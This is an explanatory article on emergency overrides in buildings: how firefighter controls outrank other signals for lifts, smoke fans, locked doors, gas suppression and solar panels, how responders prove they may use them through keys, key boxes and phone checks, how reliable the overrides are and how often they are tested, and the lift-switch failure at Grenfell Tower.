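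One lift may serve as both an evacuation lift and a firefighters lift, so its controller needs a priority order for signals. EN 81-76 has a clause on signal priorities. The firefighter's switch presumably ranks above the evacuation signals, as recall outranked them in New York's former evacuation mode. In CEN's 2001 draft of EN 81-72, turning that switch cancels every call and disables the floor buttons in the car and the call buttons on the landings.

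Firefighters who take control of a lift could leave a disabled person waiting on an upper floor for a lift that is no longer coming. Fire and Emergency New Zealand expects firefighters to need the lift while people are still evacuating, and asks building designers to involve the fire service from the concept stage. A second lift would let the evacuation continue. If there is only one, the officer in charge will have to choose whether to use it for the crew or for the evacuation.

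## Smoke control, locked doors and power: which command wins

During a fire, a building's fans can receive more conflicting commands than its lifts do. Suppose the ventilation computer in an office tower is running a fan on floor 11 slowly to save energy. A smoke detector then signals the fan to extract smoke at full speed, while a firefighter in the lobby, who knows the fire is on floor 7, wants it off. The fan can follow only one of these commands, so engineers have to decide in advance which takes priority.

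### The priority order

Smoke control keeps smoke away from people using fans and dampers, which open or close the ducts. In a tall building, the system often extracts air from the fire floor and blows air into the stairs and the adjacent floors. Air then leaks towards the fire through the gaps around doors, which makes it hard for smoke to leak out.

The International Code Council's *Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems*, chapter 9 of the 2018 International Building Code (IBC), ranks the firefighters' smoke control panel above every other control point in the building. Once a firefighter turns a fan on or off from this panel, no other switch or program may contradict the command. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* has nearly the same wording, so the ranking is law in that state.

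The automatic response to a smoke alarm comes next, ahead of the ordinary ventilation program. ManualsLib's *System Design Parameters*, a page from a manufacturer's manual, also allows the response to cancel a command from any other operator's terminal. That seems right, since the operator probably gave the command before anyone knew about the fire.

Many buildings apply this order through BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment. Each fan or damper has 16 command slots and follows the command in the lowest-numbered occupied slot. KMC Controls' *Conquest Smoke Control Manual* puts smoke control in slots 1 and 2, which BACnet reserves for life safety. If a firefighter's switch puts "off" in slot 1 and an alarm puts "on" in slot 2, the fan stays off. When the firefighter turns the switch back to "auto", slot 1 empties and the fan may start at once, because the alarm's command is still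 in slot 2.

Jensen Hughes' *KSU Convocation Center* (2025), a design for an atrium in Georgia, applies the same order as a series of checks. When an alarm occurs, the system first checks the firefighters' fan switch. If the switch is at "exhaust", the system goes straight to checking that the doors supplying replacement air are open. It checks which kind of device raised the alarm only if the switch is at "auto".

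Two standards from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) cover the rest of the system. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NFPA 92 defines design, testing of smoke control systems* explains that NFPA 92 gives guidance on designing and testing these systems. NFPA 72, the fire alarm code, covers the connections between systems. According to FacilitiesNet's *NFPA 72*, the building code requires a link from the alarm to the lifts and ventilation, and NFPA 72 sets out how that link must work.

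NFPA 92A, one of the standards that NFPA 92 replaced, required manual commands from the firefighters' panel to take precedence over automatic control. In revisions to NFPA 92, NFPA (2023) explains that laboratories test which signals take priority in smoke control equipment. NFPA 92's detailed advice on the panel is in an annex that is binding only if the local authority adopts it, so the IBC is the stronger source for panel requirements.

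Under the 2005 edition of EN 12101-6, the European standard for pressurised stairs, firefighters could override the smoke detectors that controlled a fan's air intakes. A fan drawing air at roof level needed two intakes, each with a damper that closed if smoke was detected there. Firefighters had a switch to reopen the closed damper and close the other.

When two alarms of equal rank conflict, the first usually takes priority, as with lift recall. In a manual for Trane equipment on ManualsOnline, the system responds to the floor with the first smoke alarm and ignores alarms from other floors until every alarm has cleared. Fike's *Smoke-Control Application Guide* (2008) bars manual alarm boxes from starting floor-by-floor smoke control, because someone may pull one outside the fire zone.

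### The firefighters' smoke control panel

Under the International Building Code (IBC), a high-rise building has its smoke control panel in the fire command centre, a room for the fire service. Most other buildings have it next to the fire alarm panel. Each fan has a switch with the positions "on", "auto" and "off", and each damper has one with "open", "auto" and "close". Equipment that only firefighters can control needs no "auto" position. In a complex system, the authorities may allow one switch for a whole smoke zone, or a computer screen that takes commands in plain English.

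The City of Boston's *Smoke Control Panel Requirements* (2021) specifies a side-view diagram of the building that shows which floors each piece of equipment serves and which way the air flows. Each lamp and knob should be next to the component it belongs to. A firefighter who has never been in the building can then find the exhaust fan for floor 11 by looking at floor 11 on the diagram, without knowing the fan's equipment number.

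The IBC specifies four lamp colours:

- White means that the equipment is in its normal state.
- Green means that a fan is on or a damper is open.
- Red means that a fan is off or a damper is closed.
- Amber means a fault.

The green and red lamps show the state of the equipment but not whether that state is safe. A lamp may be green while a fan is pulling smoke the wrong way. "Auto" can also mislead, because after an alarm it no longer means ordinary ventilation. It leaves the equipment in whatever state the smoke control program has chosen, though the lamps still show the actual state.

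A command can fail, so a lamp is useful only if it shows what the equipment has done. On the Trane system, according to ManualsOnline's *Associated equipment*, an amber lamp means that the fan or damper is not in the position commanded, which the system needs sensors to detect. ManualsLib's *Smoke Control Program Requirements* allows up to 60 seconds to confirm that a fan is working, and up to 75 seconds for a damper, before the panel reports a failure. A firefighter may therefore wait more than a minute to learn that a damper has jammed.

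Sensors differ in how reliably they show that a fan or damper is working. ManualsLib's *VM-1 Smoke Management Application Guide* recommends lighting a fan's "on" lamp only when a pressure difference confirms that air is moving. ACHR News' *How Reliable Is Your Smoke Control System* also accepts a current sensor, but a motor can still draw current after the fan belt has snapped. For dampers, the ACHR News article describes switches that detect blade position as more reliable than a sensor on the operating shaft, presumably because the shaft can turn without moving the blades.

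Even accurate lamps show only the state of the equipment, not where the smoke is or whether somebody has propped open a stair door and let the pressure escape. ASHRAE's *Fire and Smoke Control*, a chapter from the handbook of the American heating and ventilation engineers' society, notes that reliability data are generally not available for smoke control. It is therefore hard to know how often a system fails to do what its panel shows.

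### Protections the panel cannot override

Under the IBC, the panel overrides most of the devices that protect ventilation equipment. These include freezestats, which stop a fan before cold air freezes the water in its heating coils, and duct smoke detectors, which shut a fan down so that it doesn't spread smoke. The only exception is the power disconnects that NFPA 70, the American electrical code, requires. If a mechanic has switched off a fan's disconnect to work on the fan, nobody at the panel can start it.

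Manufacturers list more exceptions. Kidde's *Smoke Control System Design Considerations* exempts from override any control that protects against electrical overload, keeps people safe or prevents major damage to the system. Its examples include a switch that stops a fan when the air pressure gets too high, and a combined fire and smoke damper that has exceeded its temperature rating. The IBC, by contrast, requires the panel to be able to override devices including high-temperature cut-outs and heat-operated linkages.

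The conflict between these lists matters most for dampers. Firefighters may need to extract smoke through a damper that has closed to stop fire passing through a wall. Some dampers have two heat sensors to deal with this. The panel can override the first, which closes the damper at about 74°C, but not the second, which operates at a much higher temperature. Hauf's *Smoke Control* shows an installation where the damper's own temperature sensor defeats the panel's override, so the damper could stay closed even after a firefighter turns the switch to "open".

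Manufacturers have a good reason for their longer list, since a burnt-out fan or a burst duct doesn't help firefighters. But the machinery standard allows a fire pump's motor to be destroyed to keep the water flowing. An exhaust fan that could keep a stair clear for another ten minutes might deserve the same treatment, unless it has a short circuit that could start a second fire.

### An example: exhaust on the wrong floor

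Suppose a fire starts on floor 7 of a 15-storey office building where each floor has its own supply fan and exhaust fan. Smoke rises through a badly sealed pipe shaft, and the first detector to operate is on floor 11. The smoke control system extracts air from floor 11, blows air into floors 10 and 12, and starts the stair fan.

Some smoke then reaches the roof, where the stair fan takes in its air. A detector at the intake stops the fan so that it doesn't blow smoke into the stair. A crew outside soon reports that the wind has cleared the roof. The override switch described in Fike's guide can restart a stair fan that the intake detector has stopped.

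In the table, rank 1 is the highest.

| Command | Rank | Floor 11 | Floor 7 | Stair fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ventilation computer runs its daytime program | 4 | Both fans on, dampers open | Both fans on, dampers open | Off |
| The detector on floor 11 operates | 3 | Exhaust fan on, its damper open; supply fan off, its damper closed | Both fans off, dampers closed | On |
| The detector on floor 7 operates | 3, but too late | No change | No change; the panel shows the alarm | On |
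| The detector at the stair fan's intake operates | 2, for this fan only | No change | No change | Off |
| A firefighter turns the stair fan to "on" | 1 | No change | No change | On |
| The firefighter turns off floor 11's exhaust and closes its damper, then opens floor 7's exhaust damper and starts its fan | 1 | Both fans off, dampers closed | Exhaust fan on, its damper open; supply fan off, its damper closed | On |

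Restarting the stair fan helps to protect the stair but does nothing about floor 11, where the exhaust goes on drawing smoke up from floor 7. It can also make the door from floor 11 to the stair harder to open, because the fan raises the pressure on one side while the exhaust lowers it on the other. The IBC has a formula for the force needed to start a hinged door moving, which in metric units is:

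F = F_dc + (W × A × ΔP) / (2 × (W − d))

Here F_dc is the force needed to overcome the door closer, W and A are the door's width and area, ΔP is the pressure difference, and d is the distance from the handle to the latch edge. A door 0.9 metres wide and 2.1 metres high might have its handle 7.5 centimetres from the latch edge and a closer that needs 35 newtons. At 87 pascals, the most the IBC allows for a pressurised stair without a vestibule, the force needed to open it is about 125 newtons, which is below the usual limit of 133. If the exhaust on floor 11 added 15 pascals that the designer had not allowed for, the force would rise to about 140 newtons, and some people might not be able to get into the stair.

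In the last row of the table, the exhaust is corrected but air still blows into floors 10 and 12. Moving the whole pattern down to surround floor 7 would take about 12 switches, if each fan and damper has its own. Zone switches could do the same with far fewer, which is a strong argument for them. Individual switches are better when one damper has jammed and the firefighter has to work around it.

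### Electrically locked doors

A fire alarm may also have to override a building's security system. In the City of Little Rock's *Fire Alarm Sequence of Events Generic Checklist*, a pulled alarm box or water flowing to a sprinkler stops the air handlers, shuts the smoke dampers, starts the stair fans, recalls the lifts and releases the locked exit doors.

Many of these doors have magnetic locks, which are fail-safe for people trying to leave because they hold only while they have power. Some exit doors normally unlock when a sensor detects someone approaching. The IBC requires that an alarm, a power failure or a button near the door also unlock them, and the button must cut the lock's power directly. After an alarm, the doors stay unlocked until someone resets the alarm system. In Britain, BS 7273-4 goes further for the most critical doors, which must also release if there is a fault in the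 connection between the alarm and the lock.

The alarm overrides access control, but a fire door should stay latched until someone uses the handle. Otherwise pressure from a fire or a fan could push the door open and let smoke through. The IBC makes the same distinction for high-rise stairs, where doors may be locked from the stair side. A signal from the fire command centre must be able to unlock all of these doors at once without unlatching them, so that people can leave a smoky stair at another floor.

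An exit door may still be locked from the outside, so firefighters will need a key to get in. They also can't tell from the alarm panel whether a particular door will open. The alarm may have cut the power to the magnet, but a chain or bolt added later will still hold the door shut. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, quotes the annex to the 2016 edition of NFPA 72, which describes emergency control functions as "observed functions, not equipment or devices". A test of a locked door should therefore include pushing it open.

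Automatic release also lets anyone unlock a door by pulling a fire alarm. Offices can usually accept this risk, but prisons can't, so codes generally let prison staff keep control of the doors.

### Hold and abort switches on gas suppression systems

Computer rooms and archives often have systems that put out a fire by flooding the room with gas. Typically, one detector sounds a warning and a second starts a countdown, often about 30 seconds, so people can leave. A hold or abort switch lets someone delay the gas if a colleague is still inside or the alarm seems to be false.

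NFPA 2001, the American standard for fire-extinguishing gases that leave no residue, requires an abort switch to work only while someone holds it down, so nobody can disable the system and walk away. The manual release overrides the switch, so a second person can still discharge the gas while the first is holding the switch. European equipment standards distinguish a hold device, which delays the gas, from an abort device, which stops its release.

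When the person lets go, some control panels continue the countdown from about 10 seconds, while others restart it. A firefighter who expects a full countdown could have much less time to get out.

The abort switch overrides only the automatic release. The detectors and the manual release still work, and the switch cannot stop gas that has already left the cylinders. NFPA 12, the standard for carbon dioxide systems, does not allow abort switches. Carbon dioxide can kill people at the concentrations that put out a fire, so it would be dangerous to stay in the room and rely on a switch. Crews need to lock shut a valve in the gas pipe before they go in.

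From outside a closed room with gas suppression, a responder can't tell whether the fire is out or how much gas remains. Opening the door to look lets gas out and air in. A firefighter at the smoke control panel, several floors away, can do the same by extracting air from the room. Fike warns against this because it makes the system less able to put out the fire. The panel may still allow it because it has priority over other controls, so its diagram should mark these rooms clearly.

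### Firefighters' switches for solar panels and other supplies

Firefighters cut the electricity so that they can use water and work near damaged cables with less risk of a shock. British wiring rules have long required a switch for firefighters on some high-voltage lighting, such as neon signs outside shops. The switch is red, with "off" at the top and a catch to prevent anyone from turning it back on by accident. It overrides the sign's ordinary controls, but the cable that feeds the switch and the rest of the building stay live.

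Solar panels are harder to shut off because they generate electricity whenever there is enough light. Opening a building's main switch normally stops them from supplying the building, but the cables from the roof can stay live at several hundred volts. NFPA 70 has required a rapid shutdown function for most solar panels on buildings since its 2014 edition, and the 2017 edition tightened the limits. Within 30 seconds of someone triggering the shutdown, the voltage in cables more than about 30 centimetres from the array must fall to 30 volts or less. Within the array, one permitted way to comply is to limit the voltage to 80 volts.

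The position of the switch shows only that somebody has ordered the shutdown. A firefighter on the roof can't see whether the voltage has dropped in every cable, and fire may have damaged the electronics that reduce it. The panels still generate electricity in daylight, so a crew has to treat them as live even after a successful shutdown.

Batteries and standby generators create a similar problem indoors. The IBC requires standby power for smoke control, and an uninterruptible supply that can last through a 15-minute power cut for components that would otherwise lose their memory. These circuits can stay live after a firefighter opens the main switch, so the stair fan can keep running, but a crew cutting through a wall may not expect live wires.

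Cutting the power also acts as a command to other equipment. Magnetic locks without a backup supply release. Under the IBC, a power failure can start the fans that protect some stairs, which then run on standby power. Dampers may change position, and Kidde tells designers to check how this would affect smoke control.

If a chief orders the main electrical panel shut down, secure rooms may unlock and smoke may move differently through the building. If the standby supply also fails, the smoke control fans will stop, and no switch on the smoke control panel can restart them. It is usually safer to cut only the circuits that endanger the crew, after asking the building's engineer what else those circuits supply.

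## Keys, codes and credentials: proving the right to override

A lift controller gives a firefighter's key switch priority over every passenger's call, but it can't identify who turned the key, so anyone who has the key gets that priority. The lock therefore has to open within seconds for any authorised responder, including one who has never seen the building, and stay shut for everyone else.

These aims conflict because a lock that is easy for responders to open will sometimes let in an impostor, while stricter checks will sometimes keep responders out. *A Lockbox Could Make All the Difference*, by the Arizona residents' group Senior Village, describes a woman who was giving her husband CPR when the crew arrived without a key and had to break through the front door.

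The table compares the main ways of proving the right to enter a building or use an override. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Method | Who issues it | How fast it works | If someone loses or copies it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lift key for a whole region | Authorised suppliers | Seconds, if the crew is carrying it | It works in every lift in the region | Change every lock |
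| Master key for key boxes, small safes that hold each building's keys | The fire department | About a minute, including finding the right key inside | It opens every box in the area | Change the lock on every box |
| Key or switch behind glass | The building's owner | Seconds | Anyone can break the glass anyway | Nothing to revoke |
| Code | The owner or the fire department | Seconds, if the crew knows it | People can pass it on unnoticed | Change it and tell every crew |
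| Badge details given by telephone | The responder's agency | As long as the call takes | An impostor can give the same details | The agency warns the company |
| Electronic key with a PIN | The fire department | Seconds, once the crew has entered the PIN | A thief also needs the PIN | Cancel the key or PIN |

### A standard key for lifts

The 1987 edition of the American lift code let local authorities specify a uniform key for their area, according to Sedgwick County, Kansas. A timeline by the lift company Colley Elevator (2020) shows that the 2007 edition introduced one standard key for all firefighters' switches. This applied to new lifts, but Sedgwick County required the same key in existing lifts by their 2023 safety tests, and BC Safety Authority's *Safety Order* extended the common-key rule to existing lifts in British Columbia.

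ASME allows only lift personnel, emergency personnel, equipment manufacturers and people authorised to check firefighters' operation to have the standard key. The building must also keep a key for each switch in a place that responders can reach easily but the public can't. *Use of Elevator Security Keys for Construction Use Elevators* (2022), from Alberta's lift safety association, AEDARSA, explains that the code sorts lift keys into four security groups, with the firefighters' key in the group for trained emergency responders and mechanics.

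Florida limits the damage from a lost lift key by dividing the state into seven regions, each with its own key. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Uniform Elevator Keys* sets out the law, which covers buildings of six or more storeys. Authorised vendors issue the keys on written application, and applicants must explain why they want a key for another region. Fire departments are the only emergency agencies that may have one. This reduces the number of keys in circulation, but a police officer or paramedic who arrives first can't take control of the lift.

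New York City has a single key for the whole city. In *Locksmith sells city's 'master' keys, sparks terrorism fears*, Edelman, Hamilton and Greene write that a New York Post reporter bought a set of city keys from a retired locksmith for $150 in 2012. Fire department sources told them that one of the keys could send all the lifts in a skyscraper to the lobby and put them out of service. A fix would have meant replacing tens of thousands of locks, and no law seemed to require firefighters to return their keys when they retired.

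Western Daily Press' *NYC 'firefighter keys' to be removed from sale* (2012) gives a more cautious account, in which only one of the five keys might have been for lifts and another opened fire alarm boxes that the city had phased out. So it is unclear how much control the buyer of a set would have had.

In the worst misuse that Edelman and colleagues report, police said that a city emergency medical technician used his "fireman's key" to disable lifts and sexually assault women in a string of attacks before his arrest in 2010. If he had the key through his job, a ban on selling keys would not have stopped him. A record of who used each override might have helped identify him sooner, but an ordinary key leaves no record.

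In 2012, police said they could prosecute possession of New York City's citywide key only if they could show criminal intent. The city's fire code now makes possession unlawful except for ten groups, including building owners, lift contractors, alarm technicians and locksmiths. These groups need the key for good reasons, but it is hard to keep a key away from everyone else when so many people may lawfully hold it.

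### Key boxes on buildings

Fire crews can't carry a key or remember a combination for every lock in their district, as El Dorado County Fire in California points out. A key box solves this by keeping a building's keys in a safe at the entrance, which the fire department can open with one master key. NPR Illinois' *Springfield Fire Department launches residential Knox HomeBox program* (2026) describes a scheme that lends these boxes to households, because forcing a door can delay care and cause unnecessary damage.

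A key box is useless if the owner changes the front-door lock and leaves the old key inside. New York City's fire code makes owners responsible for replacing the key, and Springfield requires households to report any change of lock.

Some departments also keep other responders out. Only the fire department, not the police, can open the boxes described in Virginia Beach Fire Department's *Knox Boxes*. City of Vancouver's *Knox Box Program* describes a better arrangement for gated communities in Vancouver, Washington. The city prefers a switch triggered by an emergency vehicle's strobe light, which lets in police, ambulance and fire crews. If firefighters open an electronic gate with a key instead, it must stay open until they reset it, so the other services can follow.

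Losing a master key is expensive even if no one misuses it. After losing one, the fire department in Corvallis, Oregon, decided to replace or update every key box in the city at its own expense, according to its *Knox Box Replacement Project FAQ*. The department had no reports of related burglaries. In Phoenix, 850 keys were missing because of 15 years of poor records, and the fire department planned to change the locks on 9,000 boxes. AP's *Phoenix Fire Department loses keys for businesses* reports that some of the missing keys may have been damaged and replaced.

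Criminals have also obtained master keys. Police in Austin, Texas, found one on a burglary suspect, according to *Security for Thousands of Austin Buildings Compromised Due to Stolen Master Key* (Shepard, 2018). The city had to replace the locks on boxes at more than 6,000 buildings, at an estimated initial cost of $300,000. EMS1 later put the cost of the full upgrade at $1.8 million.

Seattle had a similar case in 2013, when police arrested a burglary suspect who had a key-box key but had never worked for the fire department. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle spending $500,000 to re-key lock boxes after burglaries* reports that the department believed as many as 40 other boxes had been compromised. The maker developed a different key and lock, but the city later had more suspected break-ins, according to TV station KIRO 7. The fire department, which had about 100 master keys for about 4,000 buildings,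 said all of them were accounted for.

The managers of one building responded by replacing the door code in its box with a phone number for firefighters to call. A thief who opens the box now learns much less, but a crew may be stuck outside if nobody answers at night.

Stricter credentials do little to stop thieves who attack the key box itself instead of using a master key. Global News reports 16 incidents of tampering with key boxes in Kelowna, British Columbia, seven of which ended in the theft of keys.

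### Glass, codes and electronic keys

A breakable window deters misuse without checking anyone's identity. The *HPC Fire Department Emergency Key Box*, for example, holds a key behind a plastic window with a hammer attached. Anyone can take the key, but the broken window shows that somebody has. This design suits a staffed lobby better than an unattended street entrance.

A code needs no hardware, and a dispatcher can read it to a crew over the radio. But people can share it just as easily, and a shared code does not identify who used it. Palm Beach County Fire Rescue's *Key Lockboxes* allows PIN-code boxes only on homes and requires electronic ones on commercial buildings. This seems sensible, since a leaked code for one house exposes only that house.

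An electronic key can combine a device with a personal PIN, and boxes approved by the San Francisco Fire Department since September 2024 require both. Tucson Fire Department (2024) requires businesses with key boxes to fit electronic locks by the end of 2026, partly because the locks record every opening. With such records, Phoenix would at least have known which of its missing keys were still in use.

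The new replacement locks have a list price of $294 each, according to Marysville Fire District (2026) in Washington State, so fitting one to each of 6,000 buildings would cost about $1.8 million. The locks also make a fire department dependent on the manufacturer. City of Chestermere's *Lockbox Program* tells owners in the Canadian city to replace their boxes by the end of 2026 because Honeywell has discontinued the product line and will end support.

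Electronic boxes can control who takes a common lift key out of a particular box, but copies already in circulation will still turn the switch in the lobby.

### Proving identity by telephone

A company that runs driverless cars may have to act on a phone request from someone its staff can't see. Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (August 2025 version) explains how responders can keep the company's robotaxis away from a closed road. The caller gives their name, agency, badge number and telephone number, and the location and reason for the closure. Tesla then keeps its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away for about an hour, unless the caller specifies a different period.

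A badge number identifies an officer, but it is a poor password because officers don't keep it secret. The plan lists the details callers must provide but gives no procedure for checking them with the agency. Calling back through the agency's switchboard would probably catch most impostors, though it could add several minutes.

Tesla asks for stronger proof before it lets a responder drive. Its representative first tries to move the car remotely. If that fails, a responder in uniform can show a badge or official identification to a camera on the car's door pillar, and the representative can then grant access to the controls. The stronger check is reasonable because an impostor at the wheel could hurt somebody, while a false road closure is mostly a nuisance. But it relies on an employee recognising a genuine badge on a screen, and a detective in plain clothes would not meet the uniform requirement.

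### Comparing a lockout with an impostor

Suppose a fire chief is deciding whether to replace a mechanical master key with an electronic key and PIN. Crews open 2,000 key boxes a year. The chief makes these assumptions:

- The mechanical key always works, but the electronic one fails once in 200 uses because of a flat battery or a forgotten PIN. This causes 10 lockouts a year.
- Each lockout costs $2,000 for a broken door. In one lockout in 500 the delay also causes a death, which the city values at $10 million. The average cost of a lockout is therefore $22,000.
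- Impostors with copied mechanical keys commit 40 burglaries a year, which cost $3,000 each. The electronic key would prevent 36 of them.

The electronic key's lockouts would cost $220,000 a year and the burglaries it prevented would save $108,000, so the chief should keep the mechanical key. The electronic key would break even if it failed only once in about 400 uses.

Nearly all the cost of the lockouts comes from a death that would happen about once in 50 years. But if the electronic key also prevented one killing by an impostor every 50 years, it would save another $200,000 a year and become the better choice. Nobody has good figures for either event, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for settling it.

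It also shows the value of a second way in. If crews could force most doors quickly, so that only one lockout in 2,000 caused a death, the lockouts would cost $70,000 a year and the electronic key would be the better choice. A strict check is safer on a front door than on a lift's override switch, because firefighters can break down a door but can't force a lift into in-car operation.

### One building or a whole fleet

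A copied key to one building exposes only that building, while a copied master key may expose 6,000. But the thief has to visit them one at a time. A thief who opens five key boxes a night can break into at most 300 buildings if the fire department takes 60 days to change the locks.

An impostor with an electronic credential for a fleet of driverless cars could do much more harm in much less time. If the credential worked on any of 1,000 cars in a city, the impostor could stop them all at once from anywhere, and cancelling the credential ten minutes later would not clear the roads. Under Tesla's plan, a car whose automatic driving has been disabled can't resume until an employee has reviewed the incident. If each review took five minutes, 20 employees would need more than four hours to restart the fleet.

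RapidSOS's *Bringing Autonomy and Robotics into Real-time emergency intelligence* proposes giving verified officials time-limited control of driverless vehicles and a remote "kill switch". RapidSOS sells software that connects devices to emergency services, and the paper is a sales proposal with no test results. A time limit would make a stolen credential less useful. But the company advertises connections to more than 23,500 agencies, and if each of them could command any vehicle, an impostor would need to compromise only the least secure one.

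Limiting each credential to a small area would reduce this risk considerably. If the 1,000 cars were spread evenly over 600 square kilometres, a circle the size of Tesla's standard road closure would contain fewer than one car on average. A responder at a single crash or fire rarely needs to command cars on the other side of the city. After an earthquake, an official might need to move the whole fleet, and the company could require a second official to approve that order.

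## Making an override work when other parts have failed

A valid key gives a responder control only if everything between the lock and the equipment still works. An override is independent of the normal controller if no single failure can disable both. Complete independence is rare, because the two nearly always share the motor, fan or latch they control. They may also share a power supply, a cable route, a program or a network, and a fault in any of these can disable both at once.

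### Hard-wired, software and remote overrides

The simplest way to let firefighters override a computer-controlled exhaust fan is to wire their switch into the circuit that starts the fan. Turning the switch to "off" breaks the circuit, so the fan stops even if the computer has crashed. The button beside a magnetically locked exit door works the same way, since it must cut the lock's power directly. A hard-wired switch is easy to understand and test, but each command needs its own wiring, and a fire can burn through the cable.

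The engineers could instead connect the switch to a second controller with its own program and power supply. One switch could then control the fans and dampers on several floors. The override would still work if the ventilation computer crashed, but it might not if there were a fault in the network that both the computer and the second controller use to reach the fans. If both run the same manufacturer's software, one bad update could also disable them together.

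A remote override sends a command over a phone or radio network, often through a company's servers, to software in the equipment. This is useful when nobody can safely reach the equipment, but every link has to work. Four links that are each available 99.9 per cent of the time form a path that is available about 99.6 per cent of the time, provided they fail independently. In an emergency, links often fail together because of a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops both the equipment and the phone masts. A power cut can also overload remote staff. During San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, driverless cars sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them.

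The hard-wired switch is clearly the best of these for a fan that only has to stop. Directing a machine is harder than stopping it, because the machine has to keep working. To take a crew to floor 10, a lift needs its motor, brake and position sensors, and usually the same controller that serves passengers. The firefighter's key switches that controller to different rules, so it does not work if the controller has failed.

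### When no single state is safe

Fail-safe design avoids some of these problems. A European lift, for example, goes into recall automatically if its connection to the recall system breaks. The approach works well when one state of the system is safe in nearly every emergency.

Often no single failure state is safe in every emergency. A closed damper stops fire from passing through a wall, but it also stops smoke from getting out. A lift that stops when its power fails will not fall, but it may trap a crew in a smoky shaft. Designers can choose the state that is safest most often, but it will sometimes be the wrong one, and the equipment can't detect when.

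The alternative is to keep the equipment working after the failure, so that a person can still choose what it does. That takes a second power supply, like the one in a European firefighters lift, or a hand-operated mechanism. Both cost more than a spring that closes a damper, and both can fail unnoticed because people rarely use them.

### How often to test a switch that nobody uses

A broken firefighters' switch in a lift may go unnoticed until there is a fire, whereas passengers will complain about a broken call button within the hour. Engineers measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the switch won't work when somebody needs it.

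Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that somebody tests the switch at intervals of length T and repairs any fault at once. At a time t after a test, the chance that the switch has already failed is about λt, as long as this is small. It rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is:

Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

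This example uses an illustrative failure rate (λ) of 5 per million hours, or about one failure every 23 years. With a test every month (730 hours), the probability that a switch fails when needed is 0.000005 × 730 / 2, or 0.18 per cent. With quarterly tests it is 0.55 per cent, and with yearly tests 2.2 per cent. If firefighters used 1,000 such switches in a year, they would expect about two failures with monthly testing, five or six with quarterly testing and 22 with yearly testing.

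The American lift code requires monthly tests of firefighters' lift controls. The Mississippi Insurance Department's *Elevator Monthly Firefighter Recall Testing*, a record form for building managers, quotes the rule from the 2000 edition. Someone must recall each lift with the key switch (Phase I) and then drive it at least one floor from inside (Phase II). Any faults must be corrected and the findings recorded.

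The form sets this out as a short procedure. The tester turns the key in the hallway, checks that the car arrives and parks with its doors open, and confirms that a call from another floor has no effect. Inside the car, the floor buttons and the "close" button should do nothing until the tester turns the key there. The tester then takes the car to another floor and checks that the doors open only while the tester holds down the "open" button. Finally, the tester returns both switches to "off" and takes an ordinary ride to make sure the lift hasn't been left in the wrong mode.

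The Michigan Administrative Code's *Firefighters' emergency operation*, in the text current to September 2024, amends the lift code to require the same test quarterly instead of monthly, with a written record in the machine room. By the formula, this triples the probability of failure and saves eight tests a year for each lift. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the failure rate, λ. At one failure per million hours, quarterly testing gives a probability of 0.11 per cent, which is lower than monthly testing gives at five failures per million hours.

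Some evidence suggests that real overrides fail far more often than 0.18 per cent of the time. The New York study that Leihbacher cites found failures or malfunctions at a third of the city's major high-rise fires in the 1990s. The rate per lift may be lower, because one fire can involve many lifts. But even if each fire involved ten lifts and failures were independent, about 4 per cent of the overrides would have failed, more than 20 times the monthly figure.

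One possible explanation is that buildings skipped the tests. Another is that the fires themselves caused some of the failures, through heat, smoke or water. The formula includes only switches that were already broken when somebody needed them, so it leaves out failures caused by the fire, which more frequent testing does not prevent.

Tests can also miss faults. The monthly test, for instance, doesn't use a smoke detector to start a recall or check that the lift will run on its backup supply. Suppose the test can't detect one fault in ten, and those faults stay hidden until the equipment is replaced after ten years. The hidden faults alone give an average failure probability of about 2.2 per cent, the same as if everything were tested once a year. Beyond a certain point, making the test more thorough improves reliability more than running it more often.

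### Why a second switch helps less than expected

If either of two switches can trigger the override, it fails only when both have failed. If the switches fail independently and are tested at the same time, the chance that both have failed at time t after a test is about (λt)², which averages (λT)² / 3 over the test interval. For monthly tests, that average is 0.0004 per cent, about 400 times lower than with one switch.

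But some events disable both switches at once. Water may run down the shared cable duct, or an electrician may make the same wiring mistake twice. Engineers call these common-cause failures. If β is the share of each switch's failures that also affect the other, the probability becomes:

Probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The table assumes that β is 10 per cent and keeps λ at 5 per million hours.

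| Test interval | One switch | Two switches, no common causes | Two switches, 10% common causes | Share of that figure due to common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.18% | 0.0004% | 0.019% | 98% |
| Quarterly | 0.55% | 0.004% | 0.058% | 94% |
| Yearly | 2.2% | 0.064% | 0.27% | 81% |

With monthly tests, the second switch makes the override about ten times more reliable instead of 400 times. A third identical switch would add almost nothing, because the events that disable two would probably disable three. Spending the money on making the two switches different, with separate cable routes and power supplies, would be better, because halving the common causes of failure nearly halves the probability that the override fails.

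### Grenfell Tower's lifts

The fire on 14 June 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Firefighters could not take control of the lifts, so they could not use them for firefighting or rescue, and some residents tried to escape in lifts that were still in ordinary service. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry established this in its Phase 1 report (2019), and its *Phase 2 Report* (2024) tried to find out why firefighters could not take control. It treats this failure as relevant to how some residents died.

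The tower had two lifts and two fire control switches, but only the switch on the ground floor was connected. Contractors had probably installed the other, on floor 2, when building work temporarily moved the entrance there in 2014, and somebody disconnected it after the entrance moved back. The lifts had no backup power supply, trap door or protection against water, so they never met the British standards' definition of firefighting lifts.

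At 01.01 Christopher Secrett, a crew manager, put a drop key into the ground-floor switch. A drop key has an end that falls into place inside the lock. He felt it engage, but it seemed to hit a stop, and turning it harder in both directions made no difference. The key then stuck, so he left it there and tried to use the lifts normally. At 01.33 another crew manager, Ben Gallagher, tried the key that was already in the switch and also failed. It was probably the key Secrett had left, so the second attempt was hardly independent of the first.

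The lift controllers do not seem to have been at fault. *Report of Dr Barbara Lane*, expert evidence to the Inquiry, quotes consultants who examined the equipment for the police. They concluded that the controllers had received no recall signal and had not been switched to firefighters' service. The failure therefore occurred somewhere between the firefighter's attempt to use the override and the controller.

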